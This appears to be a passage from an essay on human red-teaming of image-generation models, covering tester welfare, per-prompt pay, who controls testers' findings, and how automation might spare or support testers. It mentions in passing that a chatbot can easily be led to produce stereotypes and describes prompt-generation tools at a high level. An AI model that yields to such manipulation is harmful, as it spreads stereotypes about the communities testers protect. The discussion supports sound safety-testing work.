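The main objection to using more people is that the work can harm them. Rastogi and colleagues budgeted for a counsellor in Punjab, and about 39% of the students used the service. That is about 47 people if the figure refers to the 120 students who submitted reports. This is a lot for a project that also let students drop out at any time and gave them advice on coping with disturbing pictures. But the researchers don't give the students' reasons for going, and some may have welcomed free counselling for other problems. They also report no comparable figures for the other three universities.

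Pay averaged $120 to $150 per person for a project planned to last 12 weeks, or about $10 to $12.50 a week. For 524 known students and 20,553 different prompts, that is roughly $3 to $4 a prompt, before the cost of supervisors, workshops and research staff. A language model can write a prompt for a tiny fraction of that. The universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid by the prompt, which rewards quantity and may discourage a student from spending an hour on one unusual idea. Community groups without funding often can't pay, and Felkner and colleagues point out that these groups may have to ask annotators to do distressing work for free.

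Insiders may also have little control over what they produce. The students chose their own prompts, but lecturers checked their submissions. Researchers, mostly from Google, reviewed incoming prompts every week and now decide who may see the pictures. The paper acknowledges the lecturers, but none is among its 16 authors. A student who objects to a picture may not want every model to refuse to draw it, but the paper describes no role for students in deciding what a developer should do about the harms they reported.

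Some testers value the work. In Kim and colleagues' Korean study of graduates from less prestigious universities, participants felt they had learned how easily a chatbot could be led to produce stereotypes, and one wanted schools to make red teaming compulsory. People who volunteer for such a study are probably more interested in red teaming than most, but their answers are a reason to ask testers what they want before deciding to spare them the work.

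### Supporting testers or sparing them

Zhang and colleagues argue that automation should strengthen testers' agency, their ability to shape the work and make decisions that count. They object to framing the choice as fully manual or fully automated testing. In their account of content moderation, campaigners drew attention to moderators' suffering, and companies responded by automating more moderation instead of improving conditions or using moderators' expertise better. Automated filters then wrongly flagged posts on sensitive subjects such as LGBTQ issues, which could leave moderators with more to read.

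They suggest several ways for automation to help instead. It could prepare new testers with gradually more disturbing material, write variations on an expert's prompts as Seed2Harvest does, or handle obvious violations and leave the subtle ones to people. It could also turn realistic images into drawings to make them less upsetting, though this would work for only some insider harms. A drawing would still show a man waving with the wrong hand, but would probably lose the texture of badly rendered fufu.

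Testers who never see disturbing pictures don't need counsellors, which is a strong argument for automating the search for harms that anyone can recognise. There is no good reason to make a student in Kano look at gore if a classifier can detect it. The argument is weaker for harms that classifiers miss, and many of those, such as a picture of fishermen working on the wrong day, are unlikely to traumatise anyone. The difficult cases are slurs and threats against the tester's own community, because classifiers can miss them and seeing them can hurt the tester.

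Combining people with automation can also expose people to more harmful material. Checking the 138,000 pictures from Seed2Harvest at ten seconds each would take one person about 383 hours. Using only classifiers would avoid that exposure but miss the harms that only insiders recognise. A random sample of 1,000 would take less than three hours to check but might not include a rare harm.

Better working conditions would reduce the strain on testers whichever tools they use. Pendse and colleagues recommend secure employment, a clear sense that the work protects people, and "de-roling", a routine for stepping out of the attacker's role after a session. These ideas come mostly from other professions and still need testing with red-teamers. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned workshop on shared libraries of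 test scenarios and ways to calibrate automated testing against human experts.

Letting testers choose what to hand over to automated tools makes it easier to protect them while preserving their agency. One student might leave violent pictures to a classifier and check the bedtime stories themselves. Another might find stories that insult their religion more upsetting than violent pictures, and do the opposite.
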